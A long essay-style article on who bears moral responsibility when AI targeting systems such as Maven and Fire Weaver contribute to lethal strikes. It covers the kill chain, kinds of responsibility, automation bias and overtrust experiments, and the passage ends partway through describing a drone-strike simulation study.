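# Moral responsibility for lethal decisions made with AI targeting systems

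## AI-enabled targeting, the people in it, and what responsibility means

AI-enabled targeting is the use of machine-learning software to find, identify and rank the people and objects that an armed force may attack. In many systems now in service, the software makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to act on it. That person seldom gathers the evidence firsthand. It comes from satellites, drones and intercepted signals, is processed by software that a company wrote, and appears as a box on a screen or a line in a list. When such a strike kills the wrong people, philosophers, lawyers and military officers disagree about who is morally responsible for the deaths. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much the person could see and how long they had to decide, and partly because "responsible" can describe several different relations between a person and a death.

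### How a strike is prepared

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US doctrine lists six steps for targets that appear at short notice, and software can now help with most of them.

1. Find. Sensors collect images and signals, and detection software picks out objects that might be targets, such as vehicles, buildings or weapons stores.
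2. Fix. Analysts establish what the object is and exactly where it is. Software can compare reports from several sensors to see whether they agree.
3. Track. The staff keep the object in view while a decision is pending, often with software that follows it from one image to the next.
4. Target. The staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, check the strike against the law and their orders, and put it to a commander. Software can propose the weapon and the firing unit, and can produce the estimate of civilian harm.
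5. Engage. Once the commander approves, a crew fires.
6. Assess. Analysts study new images to judge what the strike did and whether to repeat it.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes three uses: describing a situation by gathering data from many sensors, predicting what is likely to happen next, and prescribing a course of action. The prescriptive use matters most for responsibility, because a commander advised to fire is in a different position from one given a map.

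Decision aids for targeting do not have to use machine learning. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, regards the radar in the F-4 Phantom he flew in the 1980s as a decision aid of sorts. The Ukrainian army's GIS Arta program pairs each known Russian target with the artillery unit best placed to hit it, and reportedly cut the time from detection to fire from twenty minutes to one. Gregory Allen, who helped write the Pentagon's AI policy, calls GIS Arta ordinary software. Machine learning has widened the range of judgements a program can offer, above all about what an object is.

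The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir develops for the Pentagon, brings most of the kill chain into one program. It grew out of Project Maven, an effort begun in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how it works, based on Palantir's public demonstrations. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar, infrared sensors and signals intelligence. Detection models trained on millions of labelled images draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool proposes a weapon and a munition for each target. Users then move a detection into what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, calls a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon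 keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes a video in which Stanley said that, before Maven, staff did this by hand across eight or nine systems.

Maven became standard equipment in 2026. In a letter of 9 March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the department to make it a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding (obtained by Reuters and carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, and linked the rise to the war with Iran. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves, in October. The user count overstates the number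 of people who take part in strikes, because Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The number who take part in any one strike may be falling. Tom's Hardware repeats a report that one US Army corps, with about 20 people using Maven, matched the targeting output that a cell of 2,000 had achieved during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

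Fire Weaver, which the Israeli company Rafael has sold to the Israeli military, is used much closer to the moment of firing. Arthur Holland Michel described it in *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). According to Rafael's own material, the system finds an enemy position, calculates which unit is best placed to fire on it, notifies that unit, and sets a crosshair on the target inside the unit's weapon sights. In one video of the software, the person's role is to choose between two buttons, "Approve" and "Abort". A soldier using the system first encounters the target at the fifth and last step of the kill chain.

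### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

Maven and Fire Weaver both count as decision support because a person has to act before anything fires. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a definition of this kind, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* discusses it alongside a July 2026 case in which a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. The New York Times later reported that operators had directed the drone to the station and that software on board had then picked the object to hit, probably some propane tanks.

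Military writers often express the difference by saying that a person is in, on or off "the loop". A person in the loop must authorise each attack, while a person on the loop watches a system that will fire unless they veto it in time. When the person is off the loop, nobody oversees the attack. Bode warns that these labels describe only the last stage of a long process. The current arrangement may also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, reported that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The revised doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

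On 4 September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, although its limits are unclear. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares this with earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. That requirement would have excluded a weather station whose data is useful but not essential to a missile battery. The adopted text may include any sensor or analytical program that can supply information for an attack. If so, the same program, doing the same thing, could be decision support when it sends a target to a commander and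 part of an autonomous weapon when it sends that target to a munition that needs nobody's approval. Its classification would depend on whether a person stands between the output and the weapon, which is why so much of the moral debate is about that person.

### The people in the chain

Many other people have shaped the strike before that person sees it. Data labellers mark objects in images so that a model can learn what a launcher or a lorry looks like. Developers decide how sure the model must be before it draws a box around an object, and what the box will look like. These choices can matter morally. When the US research agency DARPA built a system to help platoons detect ambushes in cities, its advisers on law and ethics had the developers label people only as "persons of interest", never as "threats", in the hope of keeping soldiers from jumping to conclusions. Procurement officials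 decide which system to buy and what tests it must pass first. Bode treats all of these people as participants in human control over the weapon, and on this view that control runs from research and testing through use to retirement.

Closer to the strike, analysts check a detection against other intelligence and build the case for treating it as a target. Legal advisers, whom the US military posts to commands at many levels, advise on whether an attack would be lawful. British doctrine adds a policy adviser. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* explains that the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. An operator works the system or fires the weapon, and a commander approves the attack. Above them, ministers and their deputies set the rules of engagement, the resources and the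 pace. The US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from a Pentagon directive that leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

### One strike and five kinds of responsibility

An imagined case in Holland Michel's article, adapted slightly here, helps sort out who is responsible for what. Suppose satellites detect a truck entering a city block that planners have marked as a possible rocket launch site. A decision-support system identifies the truck as a rocket carrier, recommends a strike, and advises an artillery unit to take aim. It also reports that none of the nearby buildings is civilian, but notes that nobody has yet confirmed this manually. A drone arrives and shows the truck backing into a narrow passage, where the gunners will soon lose their shot. The commander presses an on-screen button to approve the fire order. The truck was delivering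 water to a house, and the shell kills the driver and two people who live there.

Official statements about such cases rely heavily on the word "responsibility". Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Under the revised US doctrine, commanders are responsible for the effects of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". These statements make clear who has these duties, but not whether the commander in the truck case deserves blame. Answering that requires separating the different meanings of "responsibility".

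Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, necessary for blame but far from sufficient. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, illustrates it with a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a glass tube of toxins and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. The commander is a cause of the three deaths in this sense, since the gun would not have fired without the approval. The analyst, the developer, the software and perhaps a labeller who marked water tankers badly are also causes. The chapter adds that it would be absurd to hold present-day software morally responsible, because praise, anger and punishment cannot affect it.

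Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. Parents have it towards their children, and a commander has it towards the civilians in the area of an attack. It applies before anything goes wrong, so the commander in the example had it from the moment they took the post. They had a duty to take feasible steps to keep civilians from harm, which in this case included asking about the buildings that nobody had checked. A commander who asked, and got the best answer available in the time, met that duty even though three people died. A commander who ignored the note on the screen failed in it, and would have failed even if the truck had been full of rockets.

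Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a claim under the law. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible, but Lyngaas found no explicit limit in it on where AI may be used in the kill chain. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would try to establish whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output behind it. If it was, the commander is unlikely to be punished for the strike on the truck. Legislators also decide who can be held liable. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told Holland Michel that US law generally protects defence contractors. A contractor who is legally protected may still have done wrong by selling a carelessly made product.

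Moral responsibility, in the sense relevant to this debate, has two forms. One is answerability, which means owing others an account of one's reasons, whether or not one is to blame. The driver's family, the commander's superiors and the public can all ask why the commander approved the strike, and the commander owes them a reply even if the reasons were good. "The system identified rockets" would be the start of a reply, but the commander would still have to explain why that identification was enough and what they made of the unchecked buildings.

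The other form is blameworthiness. The handbook chapter defines a person who is responsible in this sense as a rightful candidate for punishment or reproach, who may receive neither. Whether the commander is such a candidate depends on two conditions, control and knowledge.

### Control and knowledge

The control condition requires that a responsible person could affect the outcome through their own choice. The commander meets this condition in its most basic form, because not pressing the button was an option and would have saved three lives. A soldier using Fire Weaver also meets it, because they can always choose "Abort".

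Philosophers disagree about how much more control than this the condition requires. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, who both wrote on machines that act without supervision, hold that a person must still be able to influence events after setting them in motion. The handbook chapter rejects this requirement with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver controls nothing at the moment of the crash, yet most people would hold the driver responsible for choosing to drive while knowing the risk. The example is persuasive, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the chapter draws. The driver did have control when getting into the car, and responsibility for the injury traces back to that choice. So control still seems necessary, although a person may exercise it well before the harm. A commander may exercise it in accepting a certain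 pace of work as much as in pressing the button, because whoever sets the pace decides how much real choice the person at the button will have. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision, which assumes one person working round the clock. Several teams working at once would have longer, so the figure is more a warning about pace than a measurement of it.

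The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and risking. "Should have known" means that ignorance is not always a defence. A driver who causes an accident by running a red light is responsible for it even if they didn't know the rule, because knowing the rule is part of a driver's role. The commander did not know that the truck carried water, but knew, or should have known, that AI targeting systems make mistakes, that planners had marked the block only as a possible launching site, and that the claim about the buildings was unconfirmed.

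What a commander can be expected to know about the software depends partly on the institution. Chapa (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* that armed forces are morally obliged to reduce the uncertainty that AI brings into a commander's predictions, both by improving the algorithms and by teaching commanders how they fail. If nobody taught the commander that the model confuses water tankers with rocket carriers, and nothing on the screen suggested it, the commander seems blameless for not knowing, but the officials who skipped the training or the tests may be to blame for their own ignorance of the flaw.

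The handbook chapter has an example much like the truck case. A soldier who shoots a suspect with an ordinary pistol is fully responsible, or nearly so. Another soldier, far away, sends a drone to search for the suspect, reviews what it finds and orders it to fire. Because of a manufacturing defect, the man killed turns out not to be the suspect. Most people, the chapter suggests, would hold the second soldier responsible but less so, and it links this to the soldier's smaller causal role. The soldier's knowledge explains it better. If a trusted human scout had pointed out the wrong man to the soldier with the pistol, that soldier would have carried out the entire killing personally but would have the same claim to leniency. Both soldiers are less to blame because they received false information from a source they had reason to trust, and how good that reason was limits how much leniency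 they are due.

### Wrong on the facts, reasonable on the evidence

Whether the strike on the truck was wrong depends on the sense of "wrong", and Chapa follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in distinguishing several. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it is wrong given all the facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it is wrong given the evidence available to the person at the time. A third sense, which Chapa sets aside, depends on what the person actually believed. It still matters because a commander may sincerely believe, on evidence too weak to justify it, that the rockets are there.

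Judged by the facts, the strike was plainly wrong, because it gained nothing and killed three people who threatened no one. Judged by the evidence available at the time, the answer depends on what the commander knew and did. A commander may have acted reasonably if they had a second, independent report of rockets, had an analyst look at the buildings, and knew that rockets from that block had killed people the day before. A commander who had only the system's identification and pressed the button without reading the note acted unreasonably, whatever the cargo was.

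Suppose that when the evidence looks this good, nine out of ten trucks carry rockets, and that this is good enough to justify an attack. A commander approves strikes on ten such trucks, and one strike kills people carrying water. The commander acted the same way each time, on equally good grounds, so it would be odd to blame the commander for that strike alone.

Commanders have long had to decide in this way. Chapa notes that in the Second World War half of the bombs on a typical American raid fell more than about 1,200 feet from the aiming point, and that laser guidance had cut that distance to 25 feet by the Vietnam War. Officers had to judge a raid by what the weapon could reasonably be expected to do. But misidentifying a target is a different kind of error from missing it. Testers can measure a bomb's scatter on a range, while the chance that a model has misidentified a particular truck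 on a particular block depends on how closely the scene resembles its training images.

Theorists of war disagree about which sense should govern. Those Chapa classes as revisionists use the facts to decide who has lost the right not to be attacked. Their critics object that a rule cannot guide action if it depends on facts nobody has. Chapa thinks the choice depends on the purpose of the judgement, and would use the evidence to assess a commander's character or blameworthiness and the facts to record which harms were just and which unjust. This seems right in the truck case, because it lets us say without contradiction that the careful commander is not to blame and that the driver suffered an injustice.

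Lawyers and philosophers also draw this distinction using the terms "justification" and "excuse". A justification shows that an act was permissible, all things considered. An excuse concedes that the act was wrong but shows that the person is less to blame for it, or not to blame at all. Someone who breaks a window to rescue a child has a justification, while someone who breaks it because a stranger shoved them has an excuse. If the truck had carried rockets and the danger to the neighbours had been proportionate, the commander could have claimed a justification. Because it carried water, anyone who judges permissibility by the facts will say that the careful commander has only an excuse, while anyone who judges it by the evidence may still call the strike justified. The answer affects what the family may be owed. If the strike was justified, they have suffered a misfortune, but if it was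 wrong and excused, somebody has wronged them, and they may have a claim to an apology and compensation even though the commander deserves no reproach.

An excuse also covers only the person who has it. The careful commander's excuse does not extend to an official who bought the system without proper tests. The commander also remains answerable, since offering an excuse is one way of giving an account. These distinctions leave open whether a person who decides to kill may ever regard the moral problem as settled, or must go on tolerating the discomfort of a problem that has no resolution, a question the political theorist Elke Schwarz raises in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025).

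## What it means for a person to be embedded in a machine system

The commander in the truck case acted on a software-generated report about an object the software had labelled, when the chance to fire was about to pass. On one view, the commander used the software as a lookout uses binoculars, and the choice to fire was entirely the commander's own. On another, the software had already made part of the choice, because it affected what the commander saw, which questions came up and what looked like a reason to fire. Writers who hold the second view say that the person is embedded in the system, meaning that nobody can understand the decision, or judge it fairly, by looking at the person alone.

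### Tools, and tools that change their users

Philosophers of technology call the binoculars picture the instrumental view. On this view, a weapon is a tool that serves its user's purposes, and the user keeps full agency and bears the responsibility. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021) treats this view as the unspoken background to most public debate about military technology, and accepts that it is reasonable for a rifle or a tank. The view is also practical, because it always leaves somebody to hold to account. Palantir and the Pentagon rely on it when they say that responsibility stays with people.

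On the non-instrumental view, a technology also influences the purposes people form and the reasons they notice, and it can do this without wanting anything. An army that can hit a moving truck within minutes of spotting it will start to treat passing trucks as things to make decisions about, unlike an army with slower guns. In the truck case, the screen showed a rocket carrier and a recommendation to fire. A commander who sees this will naturally ask whether the identification is right and whether the guns can fire in time, but is less likely to ask who on the block might be waiting for a delivery, which a neighbour might have thought of first.

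This modest version of the view is hard to deny, and it takes little away from the user's responsibility, since friends and advertisers also influence our reasons. Schwarz goes further, writing that artefacts have an "agentic capacity" of their own and that agency is spread across a network of people and machines. The history of this stronger claim begins with the first generation of computers.

### Wiener, Anders and Hayles

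Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew partly on wartime work on the automatic control of guns. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he warned about organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods". He thought it hardly matters that the parts of such an organisation are flesh and blood. A person can be part of a machine in this sense without any electronics, if the organisation uses them only to carry out one step in a process.

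Wiener added in a 1960 article in *Science* that people and machines work at such different speeds that a person may not realise a machine should be off until the damage is done, like a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He also pointed out that being able to change the machine's course is not enough, because we may lack the information to know when to do it.

The German philosopher Günther Anders tried to explain why people might want to hand decisions over to machines. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz takes up his idea of "Promethean shame", from a 1956 book whose title means roughly "the obsolescence of human beings". Anders thought that people who live among machines that engineers can keep improving become ashamed of their own inborn limits and start to judge themselves by the machines' standards. He thought they then welcome computers as "electronic conscience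 automatons" and are relieved to let them make the decision. He warned that a computer can weigh only what someone has turned into numbers, so a calculation about a war would have to enter destroyed lives as profit and loss.

In 1959, Anders began writing to Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force pilot who played a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote Anders's warning that we can now act "like screws in a machine", contributing to effects we cannot imagine. Yet Eatherly, by then a psychiatric patient, felt immense guilt. His case suggests that being a small part of a large system does not reliably make people feel less responsible, and may make some feel more responsible than their part justifies.

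In 2016 the literary theorist Katherine Hayles supplied the current term, "cognitive assemblage", for an arrangement of people and technical systems in which the information processing of each affects the others, often without people being aware of it. One example she gives is the digital assistant, which takes over some of its users' remembering and route-finding and makes their behaviour more alike. In a strike, the assemblage would include the sensors, the detection model, the screen, the analyst and the commander. The concept helps explain how a strike came about, but it does not settle who is to blame. A driver who follows a satnav the wrong way down a one-way street, for example, still pays the whole fine even though the satnav helped produce the route.

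### Schwarz's three limits

Schwarz does not try to share responsibility with the machines. She holds that moral agency in these networks must fall fully to the human, since only people can feel pity, forgive or sacrifice themselves. Her worry is that the network leaves them too little room to exercise it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision to kill requires a moral agent, and the people in the system are the only candidates.
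2. A moral agent must see herself as one, must know enough to foresee what her act may bring about, and must own the process by which she decides, free of duress and undue influence. Schwarz takes these conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.
3. AI targeting systems weaken these conditions by placing cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on the people who work in them.
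4. Nobody can count on training or better engineering to remove the limits.
5. So nobody can ensure meaningful human control over these systems, meaning control of a kind sufficient to keep people responsible for what the systems do.

Although her title refers to autonomous weapons, she includes systems that could run without a person but currently have one approve each strike. Her examples include Project Maven, so the argument covers the commander in the truck case.

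The cognitive limit concerns how people think when they work with computers. Schwarz follows the roboticist Noel Sharkey in distinguishing slow, deliberate reasoning from the automatic reasoning people use for routine tasks. Automatic reasoning plays down doubt, fits fragments into a familiar story and ignores missing evidence. People fall back on it when they use computers, especially in a hurry, which makes them prone to automation bias. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman adds that people read intentions into machines whose workings they cannot see, and come to treat the machine as the expert and themselves as novices. For example, once the system has labelled a truck a "rocket carrier", its backing into a narrow passage looks to the operator like an attempt to hide.

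This weakens the control condition. The commander can still refuse, but the thinking that leads to approval is no longer entirely the commander's own, which Fischer and Ravizza require it to be. The tendency still falls far short of duress, because a person who knows about it can try to resist it. Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might overcome it, but she doubts whether operators would ever get that experience, since frequent software updates can change how the system behaves before they have got used to it.

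The epistemic limit concerns what a person can know about the basis for a recommendation. A classifier learns whatever features happen to separate the categories in its training images. One network trained to tell wolves from dogs sorted them by whether the background was snow or grass. In an often-told story, another network seemed to find camouflaged tanks but had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Someone who sees only the label cannot detect such a mistake. Schwarz contrasts this with an order from a human superior, whose training and prejudices an operator may know well enough to judge when to object.

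Opacity bears on the knowledge condition for responsibility, because the user cannot tell which recommendations are likely to be wrong. But a user who is unaware of a particular error still knows that the grounds for the label are hidden, and that is a reason to look for other evidence or hold fire. Opacity is therefore a good excuse for missing a hidden flaw in the model, but a much poorer one for relying on the model alone.

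The temporal limit affects both conditions, because a person in a hurry has less time to find things out and to consider refusing. Schwarz cites ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. She also thinks that a system's predictions and recommendations themselves create urgency, because a suggested action looks like something that still needs to be done.

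The difference between an autonomous weapon and decision support matters more here than she allows. The Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships, finishes its work within seconds, too quickly for anyone to deliberate. A recommendation from a decision-support system can stay on a screen until somebody acts on it. The pressure on the commander to act quickly comes either from the enemy, as when a targeted truck is about to disappear, or from senior officers, who could choose a slower pace.

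Schwarz makes a good case that all three limits exist, but her fourth premise is less secure. The evidence indicates that people often reason badly with computers, and she concludes from this that nobody can ensure they will reason well enough. Nobody can ensure that a frightened infantryman with a rifle will reason well enough either, and we do not usually infer that infantrymen are beyond meaningful human control.

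### Systematic killing when a person still approves

Renic and Schwarz also argue that working in such systems for long can weaken people's moral restraint. They say that atrocities in war come from cold procedure as well as from rage, and that procedure becomes dangerous when calculation, classification and efficiency in killing crowd out all other considerations. To explain how restraint weakens, they use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in 1973.

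Dehumanisation reduces the people under attack to members of a category. In Vietnam, US commanders measured progress by body count, and soldiers came to see anyone in ordinary peasant clothes as a potential enemy. Under authorisation, people do things they would otherwise refuse to do because a legitimate authority approves. Renic and Schwarz think software can serve as that authority because it seems neutral and cleverer than its users. Routinisation breaks killing into repeated steps, which leaves fewer moments for moral questions to arise and keeps people focused on doing their own step well. Kelman thought people who work this way lose some of their humanity, since they no longer act on their own values. Renic and Schwarz compare the process of AI targeting with that of the genocides they discuss, but they do not equate the two.

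They were writing about weapons that people only supervise or do not oversee at all, which they contrast with remotely operated drones. Yet one of their main examples is the US drone programme, in which people decided on the strikes. Barack Obama said that the programme's machinery "started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone involved that it was not target practice. So human approval does not prevent the erosion they describe, though it affects each of the three processes differently.

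Dehumanisation carries over most easily, because software can sort people into categories before anyone has to approve a strike. An intelligence source said that a person hunted by drones became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", and that staff stopped using the person's name. However, Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that this happened mainly at the level of policy, and many accounts of the strikes themselves emphasise intimacy and psychological strain. Someone who has watched a man for days may find it hard to think of him as data, a difficulty that doesn't arise for someone who first sees him as a line in a list. Dehumanisation also matters less when the software is looking for equipment, such as howitzers, rather than people.

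Authorisation carries over only in part, because the person who approves a strike is an authority and cannot simply shift responsibility to a superior. Reassurance can also become dangerously circular when the approver trusts the software because the army adopted it, and the army adopted it because an approver would be there to catch its mistakes.

Whether routinisation carries over depends on pace. An approval step formally puts a moral decision back into the process. But *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) cites a report that people using Maven could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" It is hard to see how approving a target every 45 seconds could be anything but routine. Someone who approves three a day might still give each some thought.

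Renic and Schwarz's most serious charge is that autonomous weapons lack the capacity to understand what they are doing and to relent. This charge does not apply to decision support, because the person who approves each strike has that capacity, and the question becomes how often people use it. Historical examples cannot settle this, particularly when Renic and Schwarz chose them from campaigns known for their abuses. Armies also systematise restraint, through no-strike lists, estimates of civilian harm and the laws of war, and Obama's reforms were an attempt to restrain killing through procedure.

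### What AI adds to radar

Soldiers acted on instrument readings long before machine learning. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made this point in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on the risks of new military technology. As Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) summarises it, pilots, captains and missile defenders do not see enemy fighters, ships and missiles. They see what computers produce by combining data from radar, sonar and other sensors. People who get all their information from a machine cannot independently check it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's computer misidentified a British jet as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. Danzig considers it reasonable to expect accidents whenever armed forces adopt complex and opaque technologies.

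Missile warnings raise the same difficulty. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. According to a publication of the Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack up the chain of command. If being embedded in a machine system were enough to cancel responsibility, we could not praise Petrov for his judgement, or even ask whether the Patriot operator should have acted sooner.

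AI therefore makes an old problem worse. A basic radar return shows where something is and how fast it is moving, and people have to work out what it is and what to do. The Patriot's computer also classified the contact, and Maven proposes a weapon as well. AI's errors are also harder to anticipate. Radar crews can learn how weather and terrain affect a signal, but no crew would have learned to expect the result of an experiment Schwarz mentions, in which small changes to an image led a classifier to mistake a turtle for a rifle.

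Perhaps the most important change is the loss of outside evidence. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, and he had independent reasons to expect far more in a real attack. A commander has fewer such facts when one program gathers the intelligence, labels the target, estimates the civilian harm and proposes the weapon. A second source that does not pass through the same software would restore some of the commander's ability to disagree.

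### Heller's objection and the replies

A soldier who saw clearly, reasoned calmly and acted on that reasoning would lose a great deal by working inside an AI targeting system. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that no such soldier exists, citing decades of research on how bias, fear and physical limits distort human decisions, above all in combat. Recent wars provide some support for his argument. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. Soldiers without AI also jump to conclusions, misjudge their sources and run out of time.

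Heller also defends the instrumental view in a pure form. He argues that an autonomous weapon never decides anything, because it only carries out targeting rules that people gave it. When it kills, a human has decided to kill, namely whoever determined what kinds of people and objects it would attack.

In their 2025 reply, Schwarz and Renic deny that the critics idealise soldiers. They say the laws of war were made for flawed human beings and presuppose someone who understands what it is to take a life. In their view, setting rules for a system whose particular targets nobody can foresee is a different act from deciding to kill a specific person now. They add that Heller himself idealises machines. One of his figures for object recognition, just under 95 per cent, comes from a company's own material. Another comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places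 such as shopping malls and hotels.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects comparing humans with machines because armed forces mostly combine the two. Programmers and data labellers build their own assumptions into the software, and its recommendations then influence the people who use it, so an error seldom comes from only the human or only the machine. Bo also doubts that anyone has good enough statistics on human targeting errors to make the comparison.

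In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) concedes that companies exaggerate and that Israel's use of AI to generate targets is concerning. But he objects to the claim, which Bo quotes, that decision-support systems "hamper" their users' autonomy. If a system helps soldiers identify targets more accurately and fewer civilians die, he says, "enable" would be the better word, and which word fits is an empirical question. He argues that automation bias is a problem only when the system's advice is wrong, and that ignoring the advice is the problem when it is right.

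Heller has a strong case on civilian deaths. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. Anyone who refuses the comparison has to explain why more people should die for the sake of human involvement. His answer on responsibility is less satisfactory. A commander does not know in advance which recommendations are wrong. If nine trucks in ten carry rockets, a commander who approves every strike without looking is equally careless all ten times, and the system's accuracy only determines how often the carelessness kills someone. Heller's reply also fails to answer Bo's point, because evidence that a team of people and software makes fewer mistakes than soldiers alone does not show who in the team could have prevented the remaining mistakes.

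### Less responsible, or responsible in harder conditions

Embeddedness might reduce a person's responsibility, or it might only make that responsibility harder to exercise. These two conclusions are easy to confuse, and Schwarz moves between them. The conditions she borrows from Fischer and Ravizza are conditions for being responsible, so a person who fails to meet them is less responsible, or not responsible at all. Yet she ends by warning that we risk "abdicating our responsibility", which we could do only if we still had it.

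Tiredness makes it harder for a doctor in the twentieth hour of a shift to check a dose, but it does not lessen her duty to check. If she knows she is tired, she has a reason to check twice. Whether a mistake is less her fault depends on whether she could have gone home or asked a colleague, and on who drew up the rota.

A commander who chose a pace of 80 targets an hour made each target harder to check and cannot use that difficulty as an excuse. A junior operator under orders to keep up that pace, with no second source and no power to slow down, has a fairly good excuse. Many people in the kill chain will fall in between, able to ask for another report, delay a strike or tell a superior that the pace leaves no time to check. The difficulty gives them a further duty to take such steps. It excuses them only if a reasonable person in the same post could not have overcome it, or could have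 done so only through a sacrifice nobody could fairly ask of them.

Even an operator with a good excuse remains answerable, and can say what they knew, what they could not check and whom they told. That account may be the best evidence against whoever set the pace of the work. It is a separate dispute whether someone else always deserves the blame or whether there can be a responsibility gap, in which no one does.

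If being embedded in a machine system reduced responsibility by itself, an army could lower everyone's share of the blame by installing more software. Schwarz's evidence gives more support to the view that embeddedness mainly makes responsibility harder to exercise. On that view, an army that installs the software owes its users enough time to decide, a source of information that does not depend on the software, and real permission to refuse.

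## What people do when a machine recommends a target

Giving people time to decide, a second source of information and permission to refuse protects nobody if they approve whatever the software recommends. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments to find out how often people do that, and whether working with such software makes them feel less responsible for the consequences. Two recent wars provide rougher evidence.

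People can misuse automated advice in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, or an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when there is good reason to think it is more reliable than the alternative. Either tendency can lead to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

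### Contradicted by a robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone campaigns run with volunteers. In each of twelve rounds, a volunteer saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

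The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images, but fallible. In fact it processed nothing, and it contradicted the volunteer in half the rounds regardless of who was right. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. They also said that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so that volunteers would not see never firing as a safe choice. The volunteers did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct.

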